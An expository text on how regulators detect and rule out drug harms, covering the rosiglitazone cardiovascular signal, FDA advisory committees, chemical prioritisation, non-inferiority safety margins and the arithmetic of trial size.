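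Several early trials recorded more cardiovascular events among patients on rosiglitazone. According to Lebovitz (2019), in *Thiazolidinediones*, the European regulator asked in 2000 for a long-term trial, which became known as RECORD. While it was still running, Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, pooled 42 other trials, most of them short. They counted 86 heart attacks with rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. The relative risk was 1.43, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98. (Strictly this is an odds ratio, which is almost the same when events are rare.)

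This result seems to contradict the raw totals, which are misleading because many of the trials had larger rosiglitazone groups than comparison groups, and those trials also tended to have few heart attacks. *Simpson's paradox visualized* (Rücker and Schumacher, 2008) points out that the 86 heart attacks with rosiglitazone occurred among 15,556 patients and the 72 in the comparison groups among 12,277, so the crude rate was slightly lower with rosiglitazone (0.55% against 0.59%).

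Two invented trials show how this happens. In a short trial, 6 of 3,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack (0.2%), compared with 1 of 1,000 patients without it (0.1%). In a long trial, 30 of 1,000 patients on the drug have one (3%), compared with 50 of 2,000 without it (2.5%). The heart attack rate is higher with the drug in both trials, but when the patients are pooled, the rate is 0.9% with the drug and 1.7% without it. Analysts must therefore compare the groups within each trial before combining the results, as Nissen and Wolski did.

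The rosiglitazone signal still depended on the statistical method. Rücker and Schumacher cite a re-analysis in which other standard methods gave odds ratios between 1.26 and 1.36, most of them not statistically significant. Trials with few or no events cause much of the disagreement. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, of which 15 recorded no major cardiovascular event and another 21 had events in only one group.

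In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20–3 that rosiglitazone increased cardiovascular risk, but 22–1 to keep it on the market. On July 1 and 2, 2008, the agency asked its advisers to assume that any diabetes drug with a worrying heart signal would need a long-term cardiovascular trial, and to vote on whether drugs without such a signal should need one too. The panel voted 14–2 in favour, according to FDAnews' *Diabetes Drugs Must Undergo Cardiac Safety Studies, Advisory Committee Says*, though members would also accept other evidence that ruled out an unacceptable risk.

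Goldfine, who sat on the panel, explains that it accepted lower blood sugar as a sufficient benefit, so companies would have to rule out harm to the heart but not show that their drugs protected it. Critics worried that large trials would delay useful drugs. But Goldfine warns that companies have less reason to hurry a safety trial once their drug is on sale, which leaves patients exposed to an unknown risk.

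In December 2008, FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* asked companies to show, for every new drug for type 2 diabetes, that its relative risk of cardiovascular events was below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 afterwards. The events counted had to include cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, a combination known as major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE). The policy, which the agency later withdrew, left out type 1 diabetes because patients with that disease need insulin immediately to survive.

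A 2007 law allowed the FDA to require a trial after approval if there was a signal of serious risk. The FDA also applied this law to type 2 diabetes drugs that had no signal of their own. In its standard letter, it cited signals from "some medications" for the disease and stated that the available data had not excluded the same risk for the new drug.

Later evidence weakened the original signal but did not settle the question. A trial of 16,000 patients was meant to compare rosiglitazone with placebo and with pioglitazone, a related drug, for about five and a half years. It stopped in July 2010 after 162 days because of regulators' concerns about rosiglitazone. Europe took rosiglitazone off the market that September, and the FDA imposed restrictions that almost ended its use in the United States.

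RECORD had finished by then, but FDA advisers worried that its investigators had missed events, partly because doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was taking. The FDA had Duke University researchers review the original records. Their review, *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013), found almost the same result as the original investigators. A larger analysis, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), used individual patient records from 33 trials and then added published results from 103 more.

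| Evidence on heart attacks | Relative risk, odds ratio or hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| RECORD, after the Duke review | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| 2020 analysis, 33 trials with patient records | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| 2020 analysis, with 103 more trials | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |

In 2013 the FDA lifted its main restrictions on Avandia, saying that the RECORD data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007 (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). But RECORD did not refute the signal either, since its upper confidence limit of 1.59 is above the original estimate of 1.43. The largest analysis excludes an increase of 43% but not one of 30%. The FDA ended the remaining safety programme in 2015 (FDA, 2015), by which time few doctors were prescribing the drug.

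The choice of outcome also affected what the trials could show. After the Duke review, RECORD had 68 heart attacks and 50 strokes with rosiglitazone, compared with 60 heart attacks and 63 strokes with the other drugs. The hazard ratio for MACE was therefore 0.95, with an upper limit of 1.17, which looks much more reassuring than the result for heart attacks alone. MACE also leaves out heart failure, for which the evidence against rosiglitazone is much stronger. In RECORD, 61 patients on rosiglitazone developed heart failure, compared with 29 on the other drugs, and the odds ratio in the 2020 analysis was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09).

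### Why signals tend to shrink

Researchers who look for many possible harms will find some by chance. If a trial records 20 unrelated harms and the drug affects none of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant increase (1 − 0.975²⁰). With 100 harms, the chance is 92%.

A cancer signal from the SEAS trial shows the problem. The trial tested whether ezetimibe with simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering combination, slowed the narrowing of a heart valve. The investigators weren't testing for cancer, but they found 101 cases among 944 patients on the drugs and 65 among 929 on placebo. Fleming gives a relative risk of 1.55 (1.13 to 2.12) for developing cancer and 1.78 (1.03 to 3.11) for dying of it.

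Even if the drugs did cause cancer, the trial probably exaggerated the risk. For new cases of cancer, the confidence interval extends by a factor of about 1.37 on each side of the estimate, so an increase in a trial of this size is significant only if the estimate is above about 1.37. If the true increase were 10%, the trial could produce a significant result only by overestimating it, which Fleming calls "random high bias".

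A signal should be tested on data that did not produce it. Two other trials of ezetimibe with simvastatin, IMPROVE-IT and SHARP, were already under way, and researchers examined their cancer data early. They found 313 new cancers in the groups given both drugs and 326 in the control groups, a relative risk of 0.96 (0.82 to 1.12), so the signal for new cancers did not appear in these trials. There were 97 cancer deaths in the groups given both drugs and 72 in the control groups, a relative risk of 1.34 (0.98 to 1.84).

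Richard Peto and colleagues concluded that the three trials gave no "credible evidence" that ezetimibe caused cancer. Fleming objected that the data were compatible with an 84% increase in cancer deaths and called for further study. IMPROVE-IT eventually followed about 18,000 patients for a median of six years, and about 10% of each group developed cancer.

Later trials sometimes confirm an unexpected signal. A trial comparing how long diabetes drugs keep working found that women taking rosiglitazone broke bones about twice as often as women taking either of two other drugs. Lebovitz reports that RECORD later found a similar increase in women, as did a trial of pioglitazone. The pioglitazone trial also found 14 cases of bladder cancer on the drug and 6 on placebo. France withdrew pioglitazone in 2011 after a national study found a 22% increase in bladder cancer in men. A later study of 193,099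 Americans with diabetes found a hazard ratio of 1.06 (0.89 to 1.26).

Fleming gives three criteria for trusting a signal found by searching the data. The signal should be unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the number of comparisons; the drug's mechanism should make the harm plausible; and independent data should confirm it. Plausibility is the weakest criterion. Ezetimibe, for example, had a plausible link to cancer because it blocks the absorption of plant compounds that may protect against the disease.

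### Advisory panels

Regulators often ask outside experts whether a signal warrants a trial. The FDA appoints the members of its advisory committees, mainly academic doctors and statisticians, and can add temporary members for a particular meeting. Committees usually include a consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative. Members must disclose their financial interests, and anyone with a conflict cannot take part unless the FDA grants a waiver.

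The agenda in FDA's *Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2018) shows how a meeting runs. An official reads a conflict-of-interest statement, FDA staff introduce the subject, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses the agency's questions. Members vote at the same time, then explain their votes. The FDA does not have to follow their advice, as Medical Xpress' *US overturns safety limits on diabetes drug* (2013) notes.

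The FDA's staff have considerable influence over the result of advisers' votes because they write the questions. In July 2010 they gave 33 advisers five options for rosiglitazone, from withdrawal to fewer warnings. Scientific American's *Diabetes drug investigation yields unclear decision from FDA committee* reports that 21 members agreed that the drug raised the risk of heart attack compared with other diabetes drugs. Withdrawal received 12 votes, more than any other option, but 20 members voted to keep the drug on sale in some form, so both sides could claim that the vote supported them.

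A committee's vote can also shift as evidence accumulates. In October 2018 the FDA asked committee members whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new diabetes drug, even if nothing suggested one. Eight large trials had finished since the 14–2 vote in 2008, and this time the members voted 10–9 in favour, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials*.

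In 2025 the FDA began holding "expert panels" outside this system. Officials under the commissioner, Marty Makary, picked the participants, who discussed subjects such as talc, menopausal hormone treatment and antidepressants in pregnancy but did not vote. At the antidepressant panel in July 2025, most of the ten participants emphasised the drugs' risks. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel "alarmingly unbalanced" and said only one participant had described the drugs as an important treatment in pregnancy. Formal committees can also be unbalanced, but their procedures make it easier to scrutinise how members are chosen and what conflicts of interest they have.

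Formal committees also disagree with the FDA's scientists. In July 2026, one committee voted on whether pharmacies should be able to use four peptides (short chains of amino acids) in medicines they mix for individual patients. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the FDA had banned these peptides three years earlier over safety concerns, and that nobody had rigorously tested them for the proposed uses, which included wound healing and weight loss. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favoured wider access. Government scientists warned that nobody had shown the peptides to be safe or effective, but the panel narrowly backed all four, according to *FDA panel narrowly backs unapproved peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr* (Associated Press, 2026).

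Unlike the 2008 diabetes vote, which was about ruling out a particular harm, the peptide vote was about adding ingredients to a permitted list. It had no named harm or margin, so each member had to decide how much the lack of safety data should count.

### Choosing among chemicals

A regulator reviewing a new medicine already knows the substance and has to choose which harm to test for. Agencies that review chemicals already in use usually have to choose the substance first, because tens of thousands are on the market and many have little safety data.

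The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, considers only cancer. About every five years, its advisers sort nominated substances and other possible causes of cancer into high, medium and low priority. A candidate needs evidence that people are exposed to it and some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer. IARC then assesses how strong the evidence for a cancer hazard is, not how large the risk is.

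IARC's advisers gave aspartame, an artificial sweetener, high priority for review in 2019, and in 2023 the agency classified it as possibly carcinogenic based on limited evidence. At the same time, an international committee on food additives kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams a day, the amount in 14 cans of diet drink containing 200 milligrams each.

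The EPA considers many kinds of harm. In 2012 it scored industrial chemicals from 1 to 3 on hazard, exposure, and tendency to persist in the environment or build up in living things. A chemical's worst effect determined its hazard score, and a total score of 7 or more put it in the top group. The resulting list, which the EPA updated in 2014, has about 90 entries.

Since 2016 the law has required the EPA to designate chemicals as high or low priority, without considering costs. A high-priority designation starts a full risk evaluation, and within six months the agency must publish the hazards, uses and exposed groups it expects to examine. If the EPA has too little information to call a chemical low priority, it must treat the chemical as high priority, but it must still prove an unreasonable risk before it can restrict the chemical.

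The FDA had no comparable public ranking for chemicals already in food until June 2025, when it proposed a scoring method. The score would cover toxicity, changes in consumption, exposure of vulnerable groups such as children, and new scientific information. It would also consider public concern and action by states and other countries, so a chemical could move up the list without new evidence of harm.

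## How much extra risk has to be ruled out

Once a regulator has chosen a harm, it needs a number for "substantially". Fleming describes how specialists arrived at one for the painkiller celecoxib and for diabetes drugs. They judged how many extra cases of harm would be acceptable in return for the drug's benefits, then converted that excess into a ratio:

margin = 1 + (acceptable excess ÷ background rate)

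PRECISION, the safety trial that celecoxib's maker had to run, compared the drug with ibuprofen and naproxen in people with arthritis. Celecoxib relieves pain and causes fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers of this type, but the specialists judged that these benefits could not justify more than 3 or 4 extra cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 person-years. They expected about 10 such events per 1,000 person-years with the older drugs. Adding 3.33 events to those 10 multiplies the risk by 1.333, which is the margin.

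For diabetes drugs, the acceptable excess was 5 or 6 events per 1,000 person-years, in return for better control of blood sugar. The expected background rate was 20, so an excess of 5 gives a margin of 1.25 and an excess of 6 gives 1.3, the figure the FDA adopted. This ratio is smaller than the celecoxib margin but allows nearly twice as many extra events.

The calculation is simple, but it depends on a value judgement about the acceptable excess and a forecast of the background rate. Fleming points out that a margin only makes sense if every increase below it is acceptable. Anyone who adopts a margin of 1.333 must be willing to accept a drug that raises the risk by 32%.

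### The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs

Most members of the 2008 advisory committee thought it reasonable to require an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4, according to an FDA background document (2018). In its December 2008 guidance, the FDA set two limits, both for the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio.

| Upper limit in the data before approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
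| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data before it applies, if necessary from a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug if its benefits justify the risks, but the company generally has to show in a later trial that the limit is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA can approve the drug on the same condition, and a later heart trial is generally unnecessary |

Companies also had to consider the estimate itself. The FDA wrote that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. An interval around 1.5 that ends below 1.8 has to start above 1.25, so the data would be strong evidence that the drug raises the risk by at least a quarter.

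The limit of 1.8 was a screening test, meant to keep the worst drugs off the market without delaying every drug until a full-sized trial had finished. With a background rate of 20 events per 1,000 person-years, it allowed up to 16 extra events, almost three times the excess that the specialists would accept. Fleming calculates that in a trial with 122 events, a drug would need an estimate below about 1.26 to pass. A drug with no effect on the heart would have a 90% chance of passing, while one that raised the risk by 80% would have a 2.5% chance.

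This test is weakest for drugs between those extremes. A drug with a true ratio of 1.5 would pass 17% of the time. A drug with a true ratio of 1.3, which the final test should exclude, would pass 44% of the time. Patients would then take a drug that passed for years before the results of the later trial were available.

The FDA (2020) replaced this guidance with a new draft. In the draft, the FDA no longer asks all companies to rule out a specific degree of heart risk, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA updates guidance for type 2 diabetes meds* (2020).

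### Reading a result against the margin

Fleming sets out five results that PRECISION might have produced for celecoxib against naproxen. The table adapts them and adds a sixth in the bottom row. The intervals assume the planned number of events, except in the fifth row, where the trial has about twice as many.

| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Conclusion with a margin of 1.333 |
|---|---|
| 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) | Celecoxib is safer for the heart |
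| 1.12 (0.94 to 1.33) | Celecoxib is not unacceptably worse |
| 1.15 (0.97 to 1.37) | Inconclusive |
| 1.20 (1.01 to 1.43) | Celecoxib is worse, perhaps unacceptably |
| 1.15 (1.02 to 1.30), larger trial | Celecoxib is worse, but not unacceptably |
| 1.60 (1.34 to 1.90) | Celecoxib is unacceptably worse |

A hazard ratio of 1.12 is the highest that would pass in a trial of the planned size. It would not show that celecoxib is as safe as naproxen, because the confidence interval would still include a risk increase of nearly a third. Only the result in the top row would support that claim.

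The larger trial shows that celecoxib is worse than naproxen, but not unacceptably so, because the trial's interval excludes both no increase in risk and an increase of a third. The smaller trial has the same estimate but could not exclude either possibility.

Celecoxib would still have failed under PRECISION's conditions if it had produced the larger trial's result. The trial's main report, Nissen (2016), says the estimated hazard ratio had to be capped at 1.12. The upper confidence limit also had to be no higher than 1.33 among everyone randomised and 1.40 in the analysis of patients on treatment. The cap on the estimate has the same purpose as the FDA's remark about an estimate of 1.5. Without a cap, a drug that clearly raised the risk could pass if the company ran a very large trial and the increase stayed just inside the margin.

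When a result falls close to the margin, a few events can decide whether the trial meets it. At the 2018 meeting that Chong opened, the FDA official Lisa Yanoff showed two example trials, each with 611 events. In one, 316 events occurred with the drug and 295 with the comparator, and the upper limit of 1.25 met the 1.3 margin. In the other, the split was 326 to 285, and the upper limit of 1.33 did not. The two sets of data are very similar, so a regulator has good reason to look at the whole interval as well as whether the trial met the margin.

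### Ratio or difference

A margin of 1.3 allows 6 extra events per 1,000 person-years only if the background rate is 20. The FDA asked companies to include older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks and strokes, and Yanoff's figures were based on a background rate of 30. The same ratio allows 9 extra events at that rate, and would allow 18 at a rate of 60. A substance can therefore stay within a fixed ratio and still cause many extra events when the background rate is high.

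A margin set as an absolute difference can allow a large relative increase in risk when the background rate is low. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* (Azzolina, Bressan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trial of two kinds of breathing support for infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The investigators would accept an increase of up to 15 percentage points in the share of infants who needed a breathing tube, which earlier research had put at 7% to 10%. Starting from 10%, the margin would let the risk rise to 25%, two and a half times as high. At that limit, one extra infant would need a tube for about every seven treated (1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7).

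The wide margin did not affect that trial's conclusion. Fewer infants needed a tube with the new method (23% versus 29%), and the interval excluded an increase of more than 4.5 percentage points. The result of TARGIT-A, a trial of radiotherapy for breast cancer, is more troubling because, as Azzolina and colleagues note, the new treatment met a margin of 2.5 percentage points even though the relative risk of recurrence was above 2.

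The same data can pass on one scale and fail on the other. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) shows this using the design of OVIVA, which compared antibiotic tablets with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The trial's planners expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on intravenous drugs and considered anything below 10% acceptable for tablets, which let patients leave hospital sooner. In the paper's hypothetical result, treatment failed in 24 of 400 patients on tablets and 20 of 400 on intravenous drugs.

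| Scale | Margin | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 5 percentage points | 1.0 (−2.2 to 4.2) | Passes |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.20 (0.67 to 2.14) | Fails |

A rise from 5% to 10% is both a 5-point increase and a doubling, but the two margins are equivalent only if the background risk is exactly 5%. The invented data are also compatible with true risks of 3% and 7%, a difference of 4 points, which is within the 5-point margin, but a ratio of 2.3, which is more than a doubling.

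White and colleagues recommend that investigators choose the scale before the trial by imagining a slightly different background risk. For example, if the risk with intravenous drugs turned out to be 3%, they would decide whether the unacceptable risk with tablets would be 8% or 6%. Choosing 8% supports using a difference, while 6% supports using a ratio. If there is no clinical reason to prefer either, White and colleagues consider it reasonable to choose the scale that needs fewer patients. For a harmful outcome, this is the difference, which would need 800 patients in this example instead of 1,664.

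Another option is to require a treatment to meet a margin on both scales. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, a 2024 review of heart trials, suggests that this might be the safest solution. When the review recalculated the margins using the event rates the trials actually observed, the conclusion changed for one trial in four. The main concern was trials that set the margin as a difference and then had fewer events than expected, because fewer events make a fixed difference easier to meet.

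### Margins that change with the background rate

At an interim analysis of OVIVA, treatment had failed in about 12.5% of patients overall, more than the 5% its planners had expected. Keeping the margin at 5 percentage points would have meant ruling out a failure rate of 17.5% for tablets, and the trial's chance of success would have fallen from 90% to below 60%. A margin set as a ratio of 2 would have allowed failure in up to a quarter of patients. The investigators raised the margin to 7.5 points, with the agreement of the trial's oversight committees and an ethics committee.

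Changing a margin during a trial is suspect because investigators could pick one that their result meets. White and colleagues consider a change legitimate if it depends only on the background or overall rate and not on how the two treatments compare. They would prefer investigators to include the rule for changing the margin in the protocol.

*The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* (Quartagno, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents such a rule for D3, a trial of whether children with HIV can safely switch from three drugs to two. The trial's planners expected the virus to rebound in 12% of children on three drugs and set a margin of 10 percentage points. They worried that this would be too lenient if rebounds were rarer. After discussions with clinicians, they set the margin at 8 points for a background risk of 5% and at 5 points for a risk of 1%, and joined these values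 with a smooth curve. Even the 5-point margin is more lenient than the 4 points that FDA guidance recommends for similar trials when the expected risk is below 2%.

In one of their hypothetical examples, the virus rebounds in 2 of 166 children on three drugs and 9 of 166 on two. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 8.0. The two-drug treatment is clearly worse, with an estimated risk more than four times as high, but it would meet a fixed margin of 10 points. With the curve, the margin falls to 5.2 points and the treatment fails.

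Using the same data to set the margin and to test the treatment against it raises the chance of false assurance. The D3 investigators therefore use a 99% interval instead of a 95% one whenever they change the margin, which keeps that chance at about 3% or less. If the background risk is 12% as expected, the trial's power falls only from 80% to 79%.

Azzolina and colleagues propose reporting probabilities alongside the usual verdict. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely effect, and can give the probability that the true increase is below any chosen figure. For the bronchiolitis trial, they calculated a 99% probability that any increase in the use of breathing tubes with the new method was less than 15 points, and a 90% probability that the new method reduced their use. Someone who finds 15 points too lenient could use the same analysis to find the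 probability for 5 points. But a regulator would still have to decide which increase matters and how high the probability has to be.

### Asking experts for a margin

Past trials give some guidance for testing whether a new drug works as well as an old one, because they show how far the old drug outperforms placebo. Regulators can then require the new drug to keep part of that advantage. A safety margin often has no comparable starting point, and investigators do not always explain their choice. *A Bayesian non-inferiority approach using experts' margin elicitation* (Aupiais, Alberti and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that 63% of non-inferiority trials in children poorly documented their choice of margin.

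While preparing to monitor a French trial of betamethasone, a steroid that helps premature babies' lungs mature, Aupiais and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 78 obstetricians and neonatologists, 44 of whom replied. The trial tests whether half the usual dose works as well, and the investigators also wanted to know whether it increases deaths or three serious complications. Aupiais and colleagues gave the doctors the expected rate of each harm at the usual dose and asked for the highest rate they would tolerate at half the dose.

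The doctors disagreed about how much extra risk was acceptable, and Aupiais and colleagues used the range of their answers instead of a single average limit. Suppose half the doctors would tolerate 2 extra cases per 100 babies and the other half would tolerate 6. If the data give a 70% probability that the true excess is above 2 and a 10% probability that it is above 6, the combined probability of an unacceptable excess is 40%, the average of the two probabilities. The investigators would receive a warning if this figure passed a threshold set in advance.

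The doctors also rated how bad each harm was compared with death, which counted as 100. Severe bleeding in the brain scored 88, a dangerous bowel disease 70 and an eye disease 60. Aupiais and colleagues used these scores to decide how often the method could miss an unacceptable excess. They allowed a 10% error rate for deaths, 16% for brain bleeding, 25% for the bowel disease and 30% for the eye disease. Setting lower error rates for worse harms applies Rudner's argument about the seriousness of mistakes.

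A more recent survey asked how large an increase in risk a trial of malaria drugs in early pregnancy should rule out. In 2022 the World Health Organization recommended artemether-lumefantrine for malaria in the first three months of pregnancy, but parasites in East Africa are becoming resistant to lumefantrine. Researchers want to test alternatives, which might cause miscarriages, stillbirths or major birth defects. *Defining safety parameters for first-trimester malaria treatment trials* (Bivegete, Barsosio and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey, in which participants can see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. Participants were asked for a single ratio covering all three outcomes combined.

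Of the 54 people invited, 30 took part and 22 answered the question about the margin. Fourteen chose a hazard ratio of 1.2, two chose 1.1 and two chose 1.4. If 10 in 100 pregnancies ended in one of these outcomes on the standard treatment, a margin of 1.2 would allow up to 2 more.

The survey also asked whether guidelines should include a new treatment if a trial showed an 80% probability that its risk was less than 1.4 times the standard treatment's. Seven of 21 respondents agreed, ten disagreed and four were neutral. Those who disagreed were mainly concerned that the harms would be irreversible.

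Fourteen people are a weak basis for a margin. Two-thirds of the participants were clinical researchers, and Bivegete and colleagues did not recruit a group of women who might take the drugs. Twelve of the 30 participants never returned to look at the other answers, so for them the exercise was an ordinary questionnaire. The survey does make the reasons for the margin public, which many trials fail to do.

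### Margins that a trial can afford

Bivegete and colleagues told participants that a trial with a margin of 1.2 would need about 6,000 pregnant women with malaria. Several participants defended 1.2 partly by arguing that a smaller margin would require an impossibly large trial. Their answers therefore reflect how large a trial they thought was feasible as well as how much harm they would accept.

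Critics can point to other signs that sample size influences how margins are set. Ruling out a 10% increase in heart risk takes more than seven times as many patient-years as ruling out a 30% increase, according to the FDA's figures. White and colleagues allow sample size to decide whether a margin is expressed as a ratio or a difference. The D3 investigators rejected one way of varying their margin because it would have required 32% more children than they had funding for.

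The PRECISION trial recorded fewer events than planned, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2018), so the FDA first let Pfizer lower the trial's power from 90% to 80%. In 2011 the agency also let the company raise the margin from 1.33 to 1.4 for one of the analyses. With a background rate of 10 events per 1,000 person-years, a ratio of 1.4 means 4 extra events, which is still within the 3 to 4 that specialists had originally called acceptable. The new margin was therefore defensible, but the FDA allowed it because the trial had too few events, not because the agency had reconsidered what patients would accept.

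Bivegete and colleagues defend the practice. They accept that ruling out a 20% increase is the right goal, but they expect this to require combining several trials or running large studies once the drugs are widely used. A trial that could exclude a 40% increase is more feasible and would provide some initial reassurance. They warn that if researchers insist on ruling out a 20% increase from the start, no one will run the trials and women will have no reliable evidence. As countries turn to several malaria drugs to slow resistance, some women will also take the alternatives before they know they are pregnant.

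This is a good argument for running the smaller trial, but it does not make a 40% increase acceptable. The FDA separated these questions for diabetes drugs by setting a provisional limit of 1.8 and a final limit of 1.3. A similar approach to malaria drugs would need reliable monitoring after the first trial, and many countries where malaria is common lack the systems for it.

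## How large and how long the trial must be

The precision of a safety trial depends on how many events it records. Two trials that each record 600 heart attacks estimate the relative risk about equally well, even if one enrolled five times as many patients. Planners therefore work out the number of events first, then how many patients to enroll and how long to follow them.

### The number of events

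Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size and will record *d* events in total. If the drug has no effect, each group will have about *d*/2. The standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk, calculated as for the invented trial with 30 and 20 heart attacks, is then

√(2/*d* + 2/*d*) = 2/√*d*

The drug passes if its upper confidence limit is below the margin *M*. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors below ln *M*. This multiplier, *z*ₐ, keeps the chance of false assurance at 2.5%.

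Planners also want a harmless drug to pass 90% of the time. Its estimates will scatter around a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and 90% of them will be less than 1.28 standard errors above 0. This second multiplier is *z*ᵦ. The distance from 0 to ln *M* has to be long enough for both:

ln *M* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ) × 2/√*d*, so *d* = 4(*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² / (ln *M*)²

With 1.96 and 1.28, the numerator is about 42. Dividing it by (ln *M*)² and rounding up gives the numbers of events Fleming uses for the diabetes and celecoxib trials. The largest estimate that still passes is *M* divided by e^(1.96 × 2/√*d*).

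| Margin | (ln *M*)² | Events needed | Largest passing estimate | Least favourable split that passes (drug to comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.3455 | 122 | 1.26 | 68 to 54 |
| 1.333 | 0.0828 | 508 | 1.12 | 268 to 240 |
| 1.3 | 0.0688 | 611 | 1.11 | 321 to 290 |

The 90% figure applies only if the drug has no effect on the risk. For a drug with a true ratio of *R*, ln *M* − ln *R* replaces ln *M* in the formula. A trial of a drug that lowers the risk by 10% needs only about 310 events to have a 90% chance of meeting a margin of 1.3, while a trial of one that raises it by 10% needs about 1,500. A 10% increase is acceptable under that margin, but a company that expects one needs a trial more than twice the standard size.

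### From events to patients

At a background rate of 20 events per 1,000 person-years, observing 611 events requires 30,550 person-years (611 ÷ 0.020), or about 6,000 patients followed for an average of five years. PRECISION, the celecoxib trial, had a larger margin, but its expected event rate was half as high, so each comparison required about 20,000 patients followed for two and a half years.

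A trial needs 122 events to rule out a ratio of 1.8, and Fleming suggests following about 2,500 patients for two years to get them. At 20 events per 1,000 person-years, that would produce only about 100 events, so the trial would need closer to 3,000 patients.

The cost rises steeply as the margin approaches 1 or the outcome becomes rarer.

| Margin | Events | Person-years at 20 events per 1,000 | Person-years at 1 event per 1,000 |
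|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 6,100 | 122,000 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 12,800 | 256,000 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 30,550 | 611,000 |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 63,250 | 1,265,000 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 231,350 | 4,627,000 |

For margins close to 1, ln *M* is roughly *M* − 1, so halving the permitted increase roughly quadruples the number of events needed. The person-years needed are inversely proportional to the background rate.

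Ruling out a fixed number of extra events, however, takes a larger trial when the background rate is high, because a few extra events are harder to detect among many. Ruling out 5 extra events per 1,000 person-years takes about 26,000 person-years when the background rate is 10 per 1,000 and about 42,000 when it is 20 (Fleming's rounder figures are 20,000 and 40,000).

Companies can shorten a trial by enrolling patients at higher risk. At 30 events per 1,000 person-years, the trial needs about 20,000 person-years of follow-up to reach the 611 events, instead of 30,550. They can also enrol more people, since 30,000 patients followed for one year would have as many events as 6,000 followed for five. But the one-year trial would provide no data on risk after the first year of treatment.

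Fleming argues that follow-up should reflect how long patients will take the drug and how slowly the harm might develop. For example, heart damage from the cancer drug Adriamycin depends on the total dose a patient has received, so a trial cannot make up for too few years of treatment by enrolling more patients.

### A smaller trial before approval and a larger one after

Requiring a five-year trial before approval would delay patients' access to a useful diabetes drug by five years. The FDA's advisers therefore heard a proposal at their July 2008 meeting to split the work into two stages. This proposal led to the limits of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 afterwards.

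For the first stage, a company could pool the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths from the trials it had already run to show that the drug lowered blood sugar, so it did not always need a separate trial (Turner, 2020, *FDA’s New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*). The European regulator's 2012 guideline made similar demands but set no margin for either stage, according to *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015). Without a margin, a company cannot use the formula to calculate how many events it needs.

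The same arithmetic gives the chance that a drug passes each stage. With 122 events, the standard error is 2/√122, or 0.181, and the estimate must be below 1.262 to pass. If the true ratio is 1.5, this cut-off is 0.95 standard errors below it on the logarithmic scale, so the drug would pass by chance 17% of the time.

| True ratio | Passes the first stage (122 events, margin 1.8) | Passes the second stage (611 new events, margin 1.3) |
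|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | About 0.01% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | Practically never |

The second stage would catch almost every drug with a true ratio of 1.5, but one in six of these drugs would already be on sale by then. Suppose 500,000 people took such a drug throughout a five-year second trial. At a background rate of 20 events per 1,000 person-years, it would cause 10 extra events per 1,000 person-years, or 25,000 in all. The first stage is a reasonable compromise only if the second follows promptly.

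The FDA's 2020 draft guidance replaced the two limits with minimum patient exposure to the drug. Turner lists the minimums as 4,000 person-years of treatment in the main trials before approval, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. The patients must include at least 600 with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease. If a particular concern arises before approval, the FDA can still ask for enough events to exclude a meaningful risk.

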